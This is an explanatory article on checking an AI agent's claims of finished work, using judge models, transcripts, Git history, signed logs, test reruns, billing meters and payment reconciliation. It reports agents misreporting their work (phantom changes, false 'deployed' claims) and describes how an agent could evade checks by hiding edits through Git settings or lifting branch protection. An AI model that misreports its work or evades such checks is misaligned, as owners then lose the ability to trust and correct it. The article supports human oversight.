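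Judges that inspect systems are becoming a separate category. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an agentic judge as one that carries out explicit checks, such as looking up a file or the state of a system, and uses the results in its verdict. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge first lists the conditions for success and marks which ones can be decided from the record. For the rest, it sends a second model, the probe, to inspect the live system. The probe's instructions forbid it to finish or repair the task, since that would turn a failure into a success before anyone had recorded the failure.

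In the shop, such a judge could look up each refund with a read-only login to the payment processor, which would stop it from changing anything even if it ignored its instructions. The judge would then need access to a live system, which removes part of the original appeal, but its verdict would rest on the processor's records instead of the agent's transcript.

### Why ten similar judges are not ten opinions

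An owner who doubts one judge might ask several. This helps less than it seems to if they all make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this. Let *a* be the chance that the agent misses a fault in its own work, *b* the chance that a reviewer misses it, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Then:

*chance that both miss* = *a* × *b* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

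If each misses 20% of faults, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss | Reviewer catches a fault that the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column matters most to the owner, who needs a reviewer only for the faults the agent missed. When the correlation is 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of all faults catches only 40% of the faults the agent missed.

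A second formula covers larger panels. Averaging the verdicts of many independent reviewers cancels out their random errors, but errors they share don't cancel. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent ones whose average would be as reliable as that of *n* correlated ones:

*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98. As the number of reviewers grows, the value approaches 1/*ρ*, so these reviewers are never worth more than two independent ones.

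The effective number describes the reliability of an average, not the chance that every reviewer misses the same fault. To estimate that chance, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which reviewers that share a component all miss certain faults, and miss the rest independently. With the numbers above, they all miss about 11% of faults. One similar reviewer lets 12% of faults through, and adding more similar reviewers can't reduce that below about 11%. A single independent reviewer lets through 4%.

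*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

Choosing models from different developers helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and changing the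 model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

None of these three studies tested judges on agents' completion claims, and the robot experiment suggests that the correlation can be low for such claims. GPT-6 Astra recognised 81% of the false claims made by an agent running on the same model, but only 70% of those made by an agent running on Claude. The two agents' failures differed, so this doesn't mean that a model is better at judging itself. But when an agent fails because it didn't look, a reviewer running on the same model can still catch the mistake by looking.

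The worst case is a fact missing from the transcript, because every model that judges from the transcript will lack it. Adding judges can't help, even if different companies built them. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using an ordinary program for the most important checks, because it shares no model with the agent. They also warn that a program that reads the same records through the same connection will miss anything those records leave out.

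### Which claims a transcript can settle

A transcript is better evidence of what the agent did than of what is true now.

| Claim | Can the transcript settle it? |
|---|---|
| "I read every file" | Yes. Each file the agent opened appears as a tool call |
| "The tests passed" | Yes, for the tests and version in the record, if the full output is there |
| "I requested 1,200 refunds" | Usually. The requests and the processor's replies are in the record |
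| "The 12 machines are off" | Only for the moment of the last check. Someone may have restarted one since |
| "The 1,200 refunds exist and have succeeded" | No. A refund can fail after the last reply |
| "Customers now pay once" | No. The evidence is in later charges |

Even the "yes" answers hold only if the transcript is complete and the agent could not edit it. If the agent delegated some of the reading to helpers, the judge needs their transcripts too, because the main one may contain only their summaries.

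A transcript can also disprove a claim that it can't confirm. If the judge finds only 900 refund requests, and the agent had no other way to issue refunds, the claim of 1,200 is false and the owner doesn't need to ask the processor. If the judge finds 1,200 requests, all with replies that read "pending", the claim may still turn out to be true, and the owner has to look up the refunds.

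## Version control as a witness

The owner can check the claim "fix merged" without the transcript, because the shop's code repository has its own history. Most developers use Git, a version control system that stores successive versions of a project. Each developer or agent works in a full local copy of the repository, then pushes (uploads) changes to a shared copy, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub.

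Some parts of this history are very hard to change unnoticed, but whoever makes a commit can write anything in others, such as the author's name and the date.

### Content, directories and commits under hashes

Git stores everything under a hash, another word for the digests described earlier. A file containing only the word "sweet" and a line break gets a hash beginning with "aa823728" on any computer and under any file name, as *Chapter 8. Secrets Revealed* demonstrates.

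Three kinds of object make up a project's history:

- A blob holds the contents of one file.
- A tree represents a directory. In the example on Git's own site, it lists each file's name with the hash of its blob, and each subdirectory's name with the hash of another tree.
- A commit represents the whole project at one moment. According to jvns.ca's *Git's Core Data Model*, it holds the top tree, the ID of any parent commit it builds on, a message, and a name and time for both the author and the committer (the person who recorded it).

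The commit's ID is the hash of all these parts together:

*commit ID* = hash(*tree*, *parent IDs*, *author and time*, *committer and time*, *message*)

Suppose a history has five commits, A to E, and someone changes one file in B. The file's blob gets a new hash, so the tree that lists it does too, and so does B. C contains B's ID, so C's ID changes, and so do D's and E's. Only A keeps its ID. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) call this a "snowball effect" in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, and point out that a million later commits would all change the same way.

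The ID of the latest commit therefore covers everything before it. If the owner writes down E's 40 characters before the agent starts, and E is still part of the history afterwards, nobody has altered A to E in the meantime. (Hash chains give event logs the same property.)

### Branches, histories and dates that people can change

A branch is a name that points to one commit. The shop's finished code is on the main branch, and each new commit to that branch moves the pointer forward. Anyone with the right permission can also move the pointer back or to a different line of work.

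Git has ordinary commands for rewriting history. If someone changes commit B and points the main branch to the new version of commit E, the repository is as consistent as before. Only someone who kept the old ID or an old copy can detect the change. Someone who downloads the repository for the first time has nothing to compare it with, and many automated build systems start from a fresh download every time.

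Rapaport and colleagues measured how common history rewriting is using Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly crawls public repositories and keeps what it collects. They looked for commits that were present at one crawl and missing at the next. Of 111 million repositories, 1.22 million (1.1%) had at least one such commit. The true share is higher, since the archive misses commits that were added and removed between crawls.

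Most of this rewriting is probably harmless. About 38% of the alterations were in pull requests, which developers often tidy up before merging, and another 10% came from a bot that updates dependencies. But 11% were on main branches, where people expect the history to stay fixed.

People rewrite the names and dates on commits, among other things. Rapaport and colleagues traced the alterations to 8.7 million commits that someone had changed directly. In 1.16 million of these, only the metadata changed and the files stayed the same. The author date changed in 769,000 commits and the author in 667,000.

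Git accepts whatever name a user enters, so a user can put a false name on a commit without rewriting anything. In March 2021, someone pushed two commits to the PHP programming language's repository under the names of two of its developers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), the project's investigation pointed to a compromised server, not to either developer's account.

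The date on a commit is equally easy to invent, but other evidence can narrow down when the commit was made. A commit contains its parent's ID, so nobody can have made it before the parent existed. It must also have existed by the time the hosting server received it.

| Question | Does the commit answer it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did this exact content exist? | Yes | |
| Which earlier version does it build on? | Yes | |
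| Who wrote it? | No | A signature, or the server's record of who pushed it |
| When did they write it? | Only that it was after the parent | The server's record of when it arrived |
| Is it on the right branch of the right repository? | No | The server's current branches |
| Do the tests pass? | No | A test run on this commit |
| Is it in the live service? | No | Records of what the shop built and deployed |

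### The hosting server's record of pushes

The agent that reported "Done" after uploading to the wrong place shows why a commit's location needs its own check. In Yang and colleagues' account, a contributor had opened a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the project's repository. The agent pushed its merged and tested changes to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the fork, so it didn't change.

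The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts, places where two sets of changes clash. The agent tried pushing to the branch name it expected, which had no effect, and eventually realised it was using the wrong repository. It then pushed the commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to it.

The commit itself was fine. Its ID depends only on its contents, so the ID is the same in every copy of the repository and can't show which copies the commit has reached. The agent's local copy had the commit, the tests and a record of a successful push. Asking the server which commit the pull request pointed to would have exposed the error immediately.

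Git also keeps a local log of where each branch has pointed, but an agent with a command shell can edit or delete it. The hosting service keeps a separate record. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains that its record covers pushes, merges, forced pushes (which can overwrite existing history) and branch changes, and links each to the account that made it. Anyone who can read the repository can see its past pushes, according to GitHub's *view repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023), so the owner can check them with a read-only login.

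This record is stronger evidence than the agent's copy because GitHub writes it when a push arrives, and the agent can't add an entry without actually pushing. But the record identifies only the account, so if the agent uses the owner's login, its pushes will appear under the owner's name. The agent therefore needs its own account.

The record is also only as trustworthy as the hosting service. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski et al., 2025) warns that a malicious or compromised service could drop, reorder or alter entries, and its users would have no way to check. This risk matters to a large software project that expects attacks on its host. It matters less to the shop, which is worried about an agent, because GitHub has no reason to falsify the record for the agent.

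Hosting services can also block unwanted changes with branch protection, rules that can require another person's review or a passing test run before anyone changes the main branch. These rules prevent many mistakes, but they are weak evidence afterwards. The service stores them in its own database, not in the repository, so a copy of the code doesn't show which rules applied at the time of a merge. Administrators, including the agent in the shop, can also switch a rule off, push a change and switch the rule back on.

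### What signatures detect, and what they miss

A developer can sign a commit with a private key, a secret code that only the developer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that somebody used the private key to sign exactly this commit. A signature would have distinguished Popov from the person using his name, but only if someone had checked it, and nothing in the PHP repository would have forced a check.

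Signing is also uncommon. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 60 open-source repositories over five years and found that only 10% of their commits were verified. Also, if an agent works on a computer where the owner's key signs commits automatically, the agent's commits will carry the owner's valid signature.

GNU Guix, a system for installing software, checks each commit's signature against a list of authorised keys stored in the parent commit, so newcomers can't authorise themselves. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) notes that the check needs no outside service and still works years later on an archived copy.

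Signing every commit and tag still leaves branches unprotected, because Git doesn't sign the record of which commit a branch points to. As Yelgundhalli and colleagues report, Torres-Arias and colleagues showed in 2016 that the server, or anyone with permission to commit, could point a branch at any commit in the repository, even if every commit was signed. An attacker could use this to bring back an old security flaw. In the shop, someone could move the main branch back to the commit before the fix. Every signature would still be valid, and the shop would again charge customers twice once it deployed that version.

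Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a signed log of branch positions, and Yelgundhalli and colleagues built on it in a system called gittuf. Each time a developer pushes, gittuf adds an entry, signed with the developer's key, that contains the branch's name, the ID of its new commit and the hash of the previous entry. The log is in the repository, so every developer has a copy. A signed policy, also in the repository, lists which keys may change which branches.

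Suppose entry 41 puts the main branch at commit A and entry 42 puts it at B, which contains the fix. If someone moves the branch back to A without adding an entry, the branch no longer matches the end of the log. If they add an entry 43 that points to A, verification will fail at that entry unless they have a key that the policy allows. If the server deletes entry 42, the developer who added it still has a copy and will notice the difference at the next download.

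An agent with an authorised key could still add a valid entry 43, but the rollback would then be recorded under that key. The policy can prevent the rollback by requiring a second person's approval. Each approval specifies the branch, its current commit and the exact files that the change will produce, so nobody can reuse an old approval for a different change.

| Protection | What it detects or prevents | What it misses |
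|---|---|---|
| Server's push record | Work that never arrived, forced pushes, an unexpected account | Tampering by the hosting service |
| Branch protection | Changes without the required review or tests | Anything an administrator does after lifting the rules |
| Signed commits | False authors, if someone checks | Branches that someone has moved |
| gittuf | Moved branches, missing log entries, unauthorised changes | Misuse of enough authorised keys |

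Yelgundhalli and colleagues analyzed seven past attacks on code repositories, including the one on PHP, and concluded, without running a trial, that gittuf would have protected against all of them. In their measurements, the extra records made two large repositories less than 4% bigger, and verification took between 0.0015 and 0.59 seconds per push.

The protection begins only when a project adopts gittuf, and works fully only if every developer uses it. The system is still maturing. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* reports that the Open Source Security Foundation has promoted gittuf from the foundation's earliest project stage to the next one. A small shop that trusts its hosting service can use the push record to answer most of the same questions without any setup.

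### Comparing the report with the changes

Git can list every line that differs between two commits. This list, called a diff, is good evidence for claims about what the agent wrote.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each a score from 0 to 1:

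*score* = 0.3 × *scope* + 0.4 × *file types* + 0.3 × *task type*

One of the three parts, scope, is whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The other two are whether the file types it mentions appear in the diff and whether its wording suits the kind of task. File types get the most weight because they are the easiest to verify, as when an agent claims to have changed tests but the diff contains no test files.

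By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches, so the real rate is probably higher.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was "phantom changes", meaning the description claimed changes the agent had not made. That percentage applies only to the descriptions judged inconsistent, not to all pull requests by agents.

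Some of these may have been plans rather than reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents posted a description first and never finished the work. Developers accepted only 28.3% of the poorly matching pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, and abandoned work, rather than reviewers catching false claims, may partly explain the low rate.

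The 1.7% is far below the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, but the two figures measure different things. An agent can write a description that matches the diff and still make a false claim about a deployment or the cause of a bug.

veltiq's *groundtruth* automates this kind of comparison for individual claims. If an agent says that it added a function to a certain file, the tool looks for the function's name and the file among the changes. It marks vaguer claims, such as "fixed the bug", for a person to review. Its documentation is clear that it can confirm that the claimed work exists, but not that the work is correct. In its usual setup, it reads the transcript and files on the agent's own machine, so it is better at catching mistakes than tampering.

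A diff can confirm everything in a report and still leave the owner with the wrong impression. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into one spreadsheet and deleted 474 files. Everything matched when the folder's owner looked up the commit, counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared about eight of the 723 spreadsheet rows with the original notes.

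A separately written program later found 196 missing links. The agent's conversion had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes had more than one. The rows the owner checked were correct because they all came from notes with a single link. Checking more rows more carefully would not have helped much, because the missing links had no rows.

The deletion count was accurate evidence that the agent had deleted 474 files, but it didn't show whether the spreadsheet contained everything worth keeping. To check that, the owner had to list every link in the deleted notes and look for each one in the spreadsheet. This was possible only because Git's history still held the deleted files.

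### Rerunning the tests on a named commit

"The tests pass" is a claim about one exact version of the code, so a test result is useful only if it is recorded with that version. If the agent runs the tests in its working folder, the code tested may not match any commit. The folder can contain a settings file that the agent never committed, and the tests may fail without it. Results from a branch also may not hold after a merge. If a colleague has changed the main branch in the meantime, nobody has tested the combined code.

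The result should name the full commit ID, because branches and tags can move. In March 2025, about 23,000 repositories used the component tj-actions/changed-files in their automated builds. That month, an attacker with a leaked access token moved almost all of the component's tags to one malicious commit. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs*, projects that used the component by tag during the attack ran code that printed their secret keys into the build log. Projects that had specified a commit ID would have kept getting the old code.

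An agent can also hide its edits by changing how Git reports them. It can add ignore rules, which leave new files out of the list of changes; hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically; or settings that replace the normal diff with another program's output. All three also have legitimate uses.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks. When an agent finishes, a program compares its work, including any uncommitted changes, with the commit it started from, and ignores the repository's own Git settings. It also flags suspicious signs, such as settings that rewrite diffs or a starting commit dated later than the start of the run. In 44 of the tasks, it then runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests. The grader sees the results next to the agent's changes, so an edited test is visible.

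The checks in *sudo L7* run in the agent's own environment, which is why they need so many safeguards. A team can do without many of these safeguards by having a separate service download the commit by its full ID and run the tests in a clean environment. The service should take its test settings from a copy that the agent can't edit, for the reasons given earlier about graders.

### From the commit to the running software

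A tested commit is still only source code. The shop has to build it into a package and deploy the package to the live service, and either step could use the wrong version. Yang and colleagues found a case where a system was reported as "deployed and healthy", but later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

Build provenance is a record of how someone produced a package, including the source it came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Linux Foundation, grades such records. SLSA's *Build* gives the levels as follows:

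| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The build service is also hardened against attack | Tampering during the build |

If the agent builds the package on its own machine and writes the provenance record itself, the record is at level 1 and is essentially another report by the agent. At level 2, the agent can't alter the record afterwards without invalidating the signature, and the owner can compare the digest of the running package with the one in the record.

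Provenance can identify the commit that went into a package, but it doesn't show whether that commit was ever the approved version of the main branch. An agent could have the service build an unreviewed commit and get genuine provenance for it. Signed logs such as gittuf's can provide that missing evidence. SLSA 1.2 also has a source track, in which level 2 covers the code's history and provenance and level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. None of these records shows that the tests passed unless someone also records the test run.

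### Is the fix merged, and do the tests pass?

Suppose the shop's owner records the ID of the main branch's latest commit, S, before the agent starts. After the agent reports that the fix is merged and the tests pass, the owner gets the ID of the branch's latest commit, T, from the hosting server.

| Check | Where | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| S is part of T's history | Fresh download from the server | A rewritten history |
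| The diff from S to T contains the fix | The same download | A push to the wrong place, a fix that someone later undid, edited tests |
| The merge came from the expected account | Server's push record | A forced push, or changes by someone else |
| A test for double charging fails on S | Separate test service | A test that can't detect the bug |
| The same test passes on T | Separate test service | A fix that doesn't work |
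| All the other tests pass on T | Separate test service | Damage to other features |

The owner should look for the fix in the diff rather than for the agent's commit ID. Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. The combined commit has a new ID, so the agent's commit would appear to be missing even though its changes are there.

Running the new test on S takes little extra effort and makes the result on T much more informative. The test should count two charges on S and one on T. If it passes on both, it would have passed without any fix. The owner should also compare the number of tests that ran. If 412 ran on S and only 410 on T, including the newly added one, the agent or someone else has removed or disabled at least three.

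The first two checks establish "fix merged", provided someone who understands the code reads the diff. The test runs establish "tests pass" for commit T and the tests that ran. The agent might be able to use its administrator rights to lift the branch's protection, but it can't change an ID the owner wrote down on paper.

If a colleague merges another change an hour later, the main branch moves to a new commit that the test result doesn't cover. The service would have to run the tests again.

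## Counters, usage meters and bills as witnesses

Commits in the repository can settle the claims about the bug fix, but refunds and machine shutdowns are recorded elsewhere. The payment processor counts refunds, the cloud provider measures machine time, and the model provider charges for the text the model processes. An agent can't write these numbers directly, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

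### Counters, gauges and meters

A counter is a running total that only goes up. In Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, a counter drops to zero only when the program that keeps it restarts. A gauge is a number that can go up or down, such as the number of processes running now. A meter is a running total that a supplier keeps to charge its customers, as an electricity company does.

| | Counter | Gauge | Supplier's meter |
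|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Refund requests since the program started | Machines running now | Machine-hours this month |
| **Who moves it** | The program that does the counting | Anyone who changes the quantity | The supplier |
| **Who can reset it** | Anyone who can restart the program | Anyone who can change the quantity back | The supplier, which starts again each billing period |
| **What it bounds** | The number of events between two readings | Only the state at that moment | The use between two readings |

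If the shop's payment software counts refunds, the agent can edit what makes the count go up, as with the dashboard fed by the agent's own log lines. The payment processor's count doesn't have this weakness.

A gauge can also hide changes that cancel out. If the number of running machines is 30 before and after the run, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have stopped 12 machines while another program started 12 new ones.

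### What a counter can refute

Suppose the processor had counted 5,310 refunds before the agent started. If the count is still 5,310 afterwards, the claim of 1,200 refunds is false. If it is 6,210, the agent made at most 900:

*refunds the agent made* ≤ *later count* − *earlier count*

This holds only if every refund passes through the counter, the count is up to date, and nobody has reset it in between.

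A rise of exactly 1,200 is much weaker evidence for the agent's claim than a smaller rise is against it. A colleague may have issued 100 of the refunds, or the agent may have refunded the wrong customers. The count is still worth checking first, because it takes seconds and a low number is enough to reject the claim.

Meters that measure effort work the same way. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Suppose an agent reports that it read 500 documents of 2,000 tokens each, sending each to the model separately. The provider should have charged for at least 1,000,000 input tokens. If it charged for only 320,000, the agent read at most 160 documents. But a charge for 1,000,000 doesn't show that the agent read all 500, because it could have read 250 of them twice.

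Some gauges hardly respond to the amount of work at all. Urista (2026), in *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, ran a language model on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, at loads from 3.7 to 26.9 completed requests a second. The chip's utilisation gauge read 97–99% throughout, although the highest load was seven times the lowest. Anyone who took "99% busy" as a sign that a large job was under way could have been looking at a small one. (The chip's power draw did follow the load.)

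### Resets, double counting, delay and shared use

When a Prometheus counter falls, the monitoring software treats the fall as a restart of the program and adjusts its calculation, according to DZone. If the readings are 5,000 and then 300, it adds 300. It still misses any events between the last reading and the restart, and it can't detect a restart if the counter climbs past its old value before the next reading. If the counter reads 200, restarts, and then reads 450, the software adds 250 when at least 450 events happened. Taking readings often and recording the program's start time with each one addresses these errors. A missed reading does less harm because the next one still includes the whole increase, according to Packt's *A tour of the four core metric types*.

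A count of refund requests can be higher than the number of refunds, because an agent that gets no reply may send the same request again. Counting distinct refund IDs avoids this double counting.

The same thing happens with money when two systems record one payment. Urista simulated a company that sends most of its model requests through a gateway, a service that forwards and logs them. The gateway's log and the company's own servers came to $41,420 for the month. Adding the bills from the model providers raised the total to $57,813, but $11,815 of that was gateway traffic counted a second time. Leaving the bills out missed $4,578 spent by a team that had bypassed the gateway. The true total was $45,998. The remedy is to choose one source for each kind of spending and use the others only as a check.

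Late records are more dangerous for some claims than for others. If a refund is recorded late, an honest agent looks dishonest, and someone will probably investigate. But late machine charges make a false shutdown claim look true, because the owner expects to see no charges. This could easily have happened in January 2026. *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery* (Cerrato, 2026) reproduces Google's notices that cost data from 10 January onwards might be missing from customers' billing exports, and that it had fixed the problem on 18 January. A script that read only the export could have found no machine charges for those days even if machines were running, although Google's billing console stayed accurate.

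The owner can guard against this by also checking the charges for something that is certainly still running, such as the shop's main web server. If that has no charges for the day either, the data hasn't arrived.

When several agents or customers share a server, it is hard to tell how much of the metered usage each one caused. On Urista's chip, several simulated customers shared one model. For a customer who sent long texts and received short answers, dividing the bill by tokens gave a share 12 to 14 percentage points larger than dividing it by time. Urista doesn't treat either method as the truth, so one agent's reported share of a server depends partly on the accounting method chosen.

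Labels help assign costs, but they can also create false confidence. In another of Urista's simulations, a team had labelled only the lead member of each group of servers, which left 66% of the month's bill without an owner. Using a different label as a fallback cut that to 4%, but it assigned 61% of the bill to "vllm", which is the name of a piece of software rather than an owner. For a single agent, the best remedy is an account or key that nobody else uses, set up before the run.

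### Database rows and hardware counters

The number of rows in a database table is a gauge, because it can fall as well as rise. If the shop's own refund table grows by 1,200 rows, at least that many were added. The growth doesn't show whether money moved, because an agent with write access could have added the rows without contacting the processor.

Many databases number rows automatically, and these numbers behave more like a counter because the database doesn't normally reuse them after a deletion. Suppose the table had 8,000 rows numbered 1 to 8,000, and now has 9,200 rows with a highest number of 9,230, so 30 numbers are missing. Somebody may have deleted 30 rows, but failed attempts to add a row can also use up numbers. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. A database administrator can reset the numbering.

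Hardware can rule out resets more firmly. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can hold a counter that software can raise but not lower. Deleting the counter and creating a new one doesn't reset the count, because the new counter starts no lower than the highest value any earlier counter on the chip reached.

Such a counter helps detect old copies of a file. A program can raise the counter each time it saves the file and store the new value in the file under a signature. If the chip reads 42 and the file contains 41, somebody has probably restored an earlier version. The chip protects the count, but an agent with permission to raise it can do so without doing any work, so a higher count doesn't prove that work was done.

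### 1,200 reported, 1,163 settled

Reconciliation means comparing two parties' records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. It is informative only if the parties made their records separately. If a shop copies its total from its payment processor, the two totals will agree even when both are wrong.

Comparing the totals also checks whether someone has read all the data. An early version of Urista's software read only the first page of each model provider's billing records. In a test against simulated providers, it reported about a quarter of the true spending, with no error message. The result looked like a cheap month, but comparing it with the invoice would have revealed the shortfall.

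Suppose the agent reports 1,200 refunds of $40 each, and the owner downloads the processor's ledger a few days later:

| Record | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report: issued | 1,200 | $48,000 |
| Processor's ledger: settled | 1,163 | $46,520 |
| Processor's ledger: rejected | 37 | $1,480 |

The two parts of the ledger add up to 1,200, so the agent probably counted its requests correctly. It may have reported before any bank rejected a refund. But the acceptance condition is a successful refund for every extra charge, so the claim is false, and 37 customers are still owed money.

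The 37 rejections also mean something different from 37 missing entries. If the ledger showed 1,163 settled refunds and nothing else, the agent might never have requested the others, or the download might be incomplete. The owner should therefore check that the parts account for the whole:

*requested* = *settled* + *rejected* + *pending* + *requiring action* + *cancelled*

When a bank can't process a refund, it returns the money, and Stripe adds it back to the merchant's balance under a separate transaction ID. The original refund stays in the ledger, so someone who adds up only the money going out could find 1,200 payments and $48,000 and miss the $1,480 that came back. Stripe's *Balance report* lists the number of transactions and the gross and net amounts in each category, so the owner can see both the money that went out and the money that came back.

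The 1,163 figure is also provisional. For refunds that need the customer's bank details, Stripe uses "succeeded" to mean that the money is expected to arrive. A failed refund can take 30 days to come back, so the owner should download the ledger again after a month.

The owner can't see the customer's bank account, but the shop's own bank provides a third record. If the shop has automatic payouts, Stripe's *Payout reconciliation report* matches each deposit in the shop's bank account with the transactions it covers. Suppose the shop took $70,000 in new sales over the same period. Ignoring fees, it should receive $22,000 if all 1,200 refunds went through and $23,480 if 37 came back. The $1,480 difference is easy to see on a bank statement once the returned money has arrived.

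The owner still has to match refunds to charges one by one. Stripe doesn't allow refunds on a charge to exceed the original amount, but each of these customers has two charges, and the agent could refund both. The matching should include disputes too, because a customer who paid by bank debit might also have asked their bank to reverse the charge. Stripe warns that the customer can then receive two credits, one from the refund and one from the dispute.

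Sending the 37 refunds again probably won't work if the customers' cards or accounts are closed, because Stripe can return money only to the original payment method. The shop has to pay these customers some other way, such as by bank transfer. Those payments won't appear in the processor's ledger, which will still show 1,163 refunds after every customer has been repaid. A complete record will then require both the ledger and the bank statement.

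### What cloud providers charge for

Cloud providers meter machine time, storage and network addresses separately, so turning off a machine ends only some of the charges. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges for each second a machine runs, even if it is idle, with a minimum of one minute. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* explains that this charge ends when someone stops the machine, but charges for its disks and any fixed internet address continue.

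On Azure, Microsoft distinguishes between a machine that is "Stopped" and one that is "Deallocated". A stopped machine still occupies its place on Microsoft's hardware, and the customer still pays for it. Shutting the machine down from inside, as an agent with a command shell might do, leaves it in the "Stopped" state.

| What the agent does | Charge for machine time | What the shop may still pay for |
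|---|---|---|
| Stops a machine on AWS | Ends | Disks, fixed addresses |
| Terminates (permanently deletes) it on AWS | Ends | Remaining disks, fixed addresses, reservations |
| Shuts it down from inside on Azure | Continues | Disks, networking |
| Deallocates it on Azure | Ends | Disks, networking |

An Azure agent could therefore report truthfully that the 12 machines are off while the shop goes on paying the full price. The bill would show that the shutdown had not achieved its purpose, though it could be mistaken for evidence that the claim was false. A reservation, in which the customer commits to a machine for a fixed term at a lower price, has a similar effect on AWS, where the charge can run until the end of the term. Leftover charges are common enough that AWS has a help page, *Why was I charged for Amazon EC2*, for customers who still see them after terminating everything.

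AWS's detailed billing report can break costs down by hour, by individual machine, or by tags the customer defines. AWS updates it at least once a day, but services report their usage at different times. The figures are estimates until AWS issues the invoice at the end of the month, and refunds or credits can change them after that. According to AWS's *Viewing your finalized report*, a line is final once it contains an invoice ID.

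Google Cloud doesn't guarantee how quickly billing data will reach a customer's export. Its *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* also warns that new labels apply only to future records. If the owner labels the 12 machines after the agent has finished, the export won't identify them by that label in the earlier data, so there will be no baseline to compare with. A forum post, *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?*, quotes Google documentation saying that usage that arrives late at the end of a month may appear on the next month's invoice.

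The owner should read these figures in the provider's own console where possible. AWS delivers its detailed report to storage in the customer's account, and Google's standard export goes to a dataset the customer controls. An agent that administers the account might be able to change either copy, and Google can't restore records deleted from its export. Google also has a billing dataset in preview that it provides itself and describes as immutable.

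### $9.60 a day

Suppose each of the shop's 12 machines costs $0.40 an hour on AWS, with no reservations. Together they cost:

12 × 24 × $0.40 = $115.20 a day

At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the agent reports that all 12 machines are off. Tuesday's charges will be about $72 even if this is true, because the machines had already run for 15 hours that day. Wednesday is the first full day whose charges can test the claim, and the owner should probably wait until Thursday or Friday to read them.

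If Wednesday's charges for the 12 machines are zero, the claim is probably true, at least for that day. If they are still $115.20, the machines were running, or someone started them again. If they are $9.60, one machine is probably still on, since 24 hours × $0.40 = $9.60.

But the $9.60 charge only means that the shop used 24 machine-hours. All 12 machines could have run for two hours each, perhaps because a scheduled job starts them every night. That would need a different remedy, so the owner should check each machine's hourly charges before asking the agent to switch off the "last" one.

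The daily total can't show whether the agent stopped the right machines. If the shop has 30 identical machines, its bill falls by $115.20 a day whichever 12 the agent stops. A breakdown by machine can show this, provided the owner has a list of the right 12 from before the run. The breakdown also remains available after AWS drops a terminated machine from its list of machines, which it does after a short while.

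No breakdown of the bill shows whether the machines on the list were actually unused. AWS charges the same for an idle machine as for a busy one, so one of them could run the month-end accounts and the bill would look no different.

The machine charges also look the same whether the agent stopped the machines or terminated them. The owner can restart a stopped machine, but terminating one deletes its main disk by default. If the disk charges fall along with the machine charges, the owner should find out why immediately, because the agent may have deleted data that the shop needs.

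### When the supplier's meter is wrong

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a supplier's bill is grade 1 evidence because the supplier could alter it. But a dishonest supplier would normally gain by recording too much use, not too little. So if a bill shows no charge for a machine, that is better evidence that the machine was off than a charge would be that it was on.

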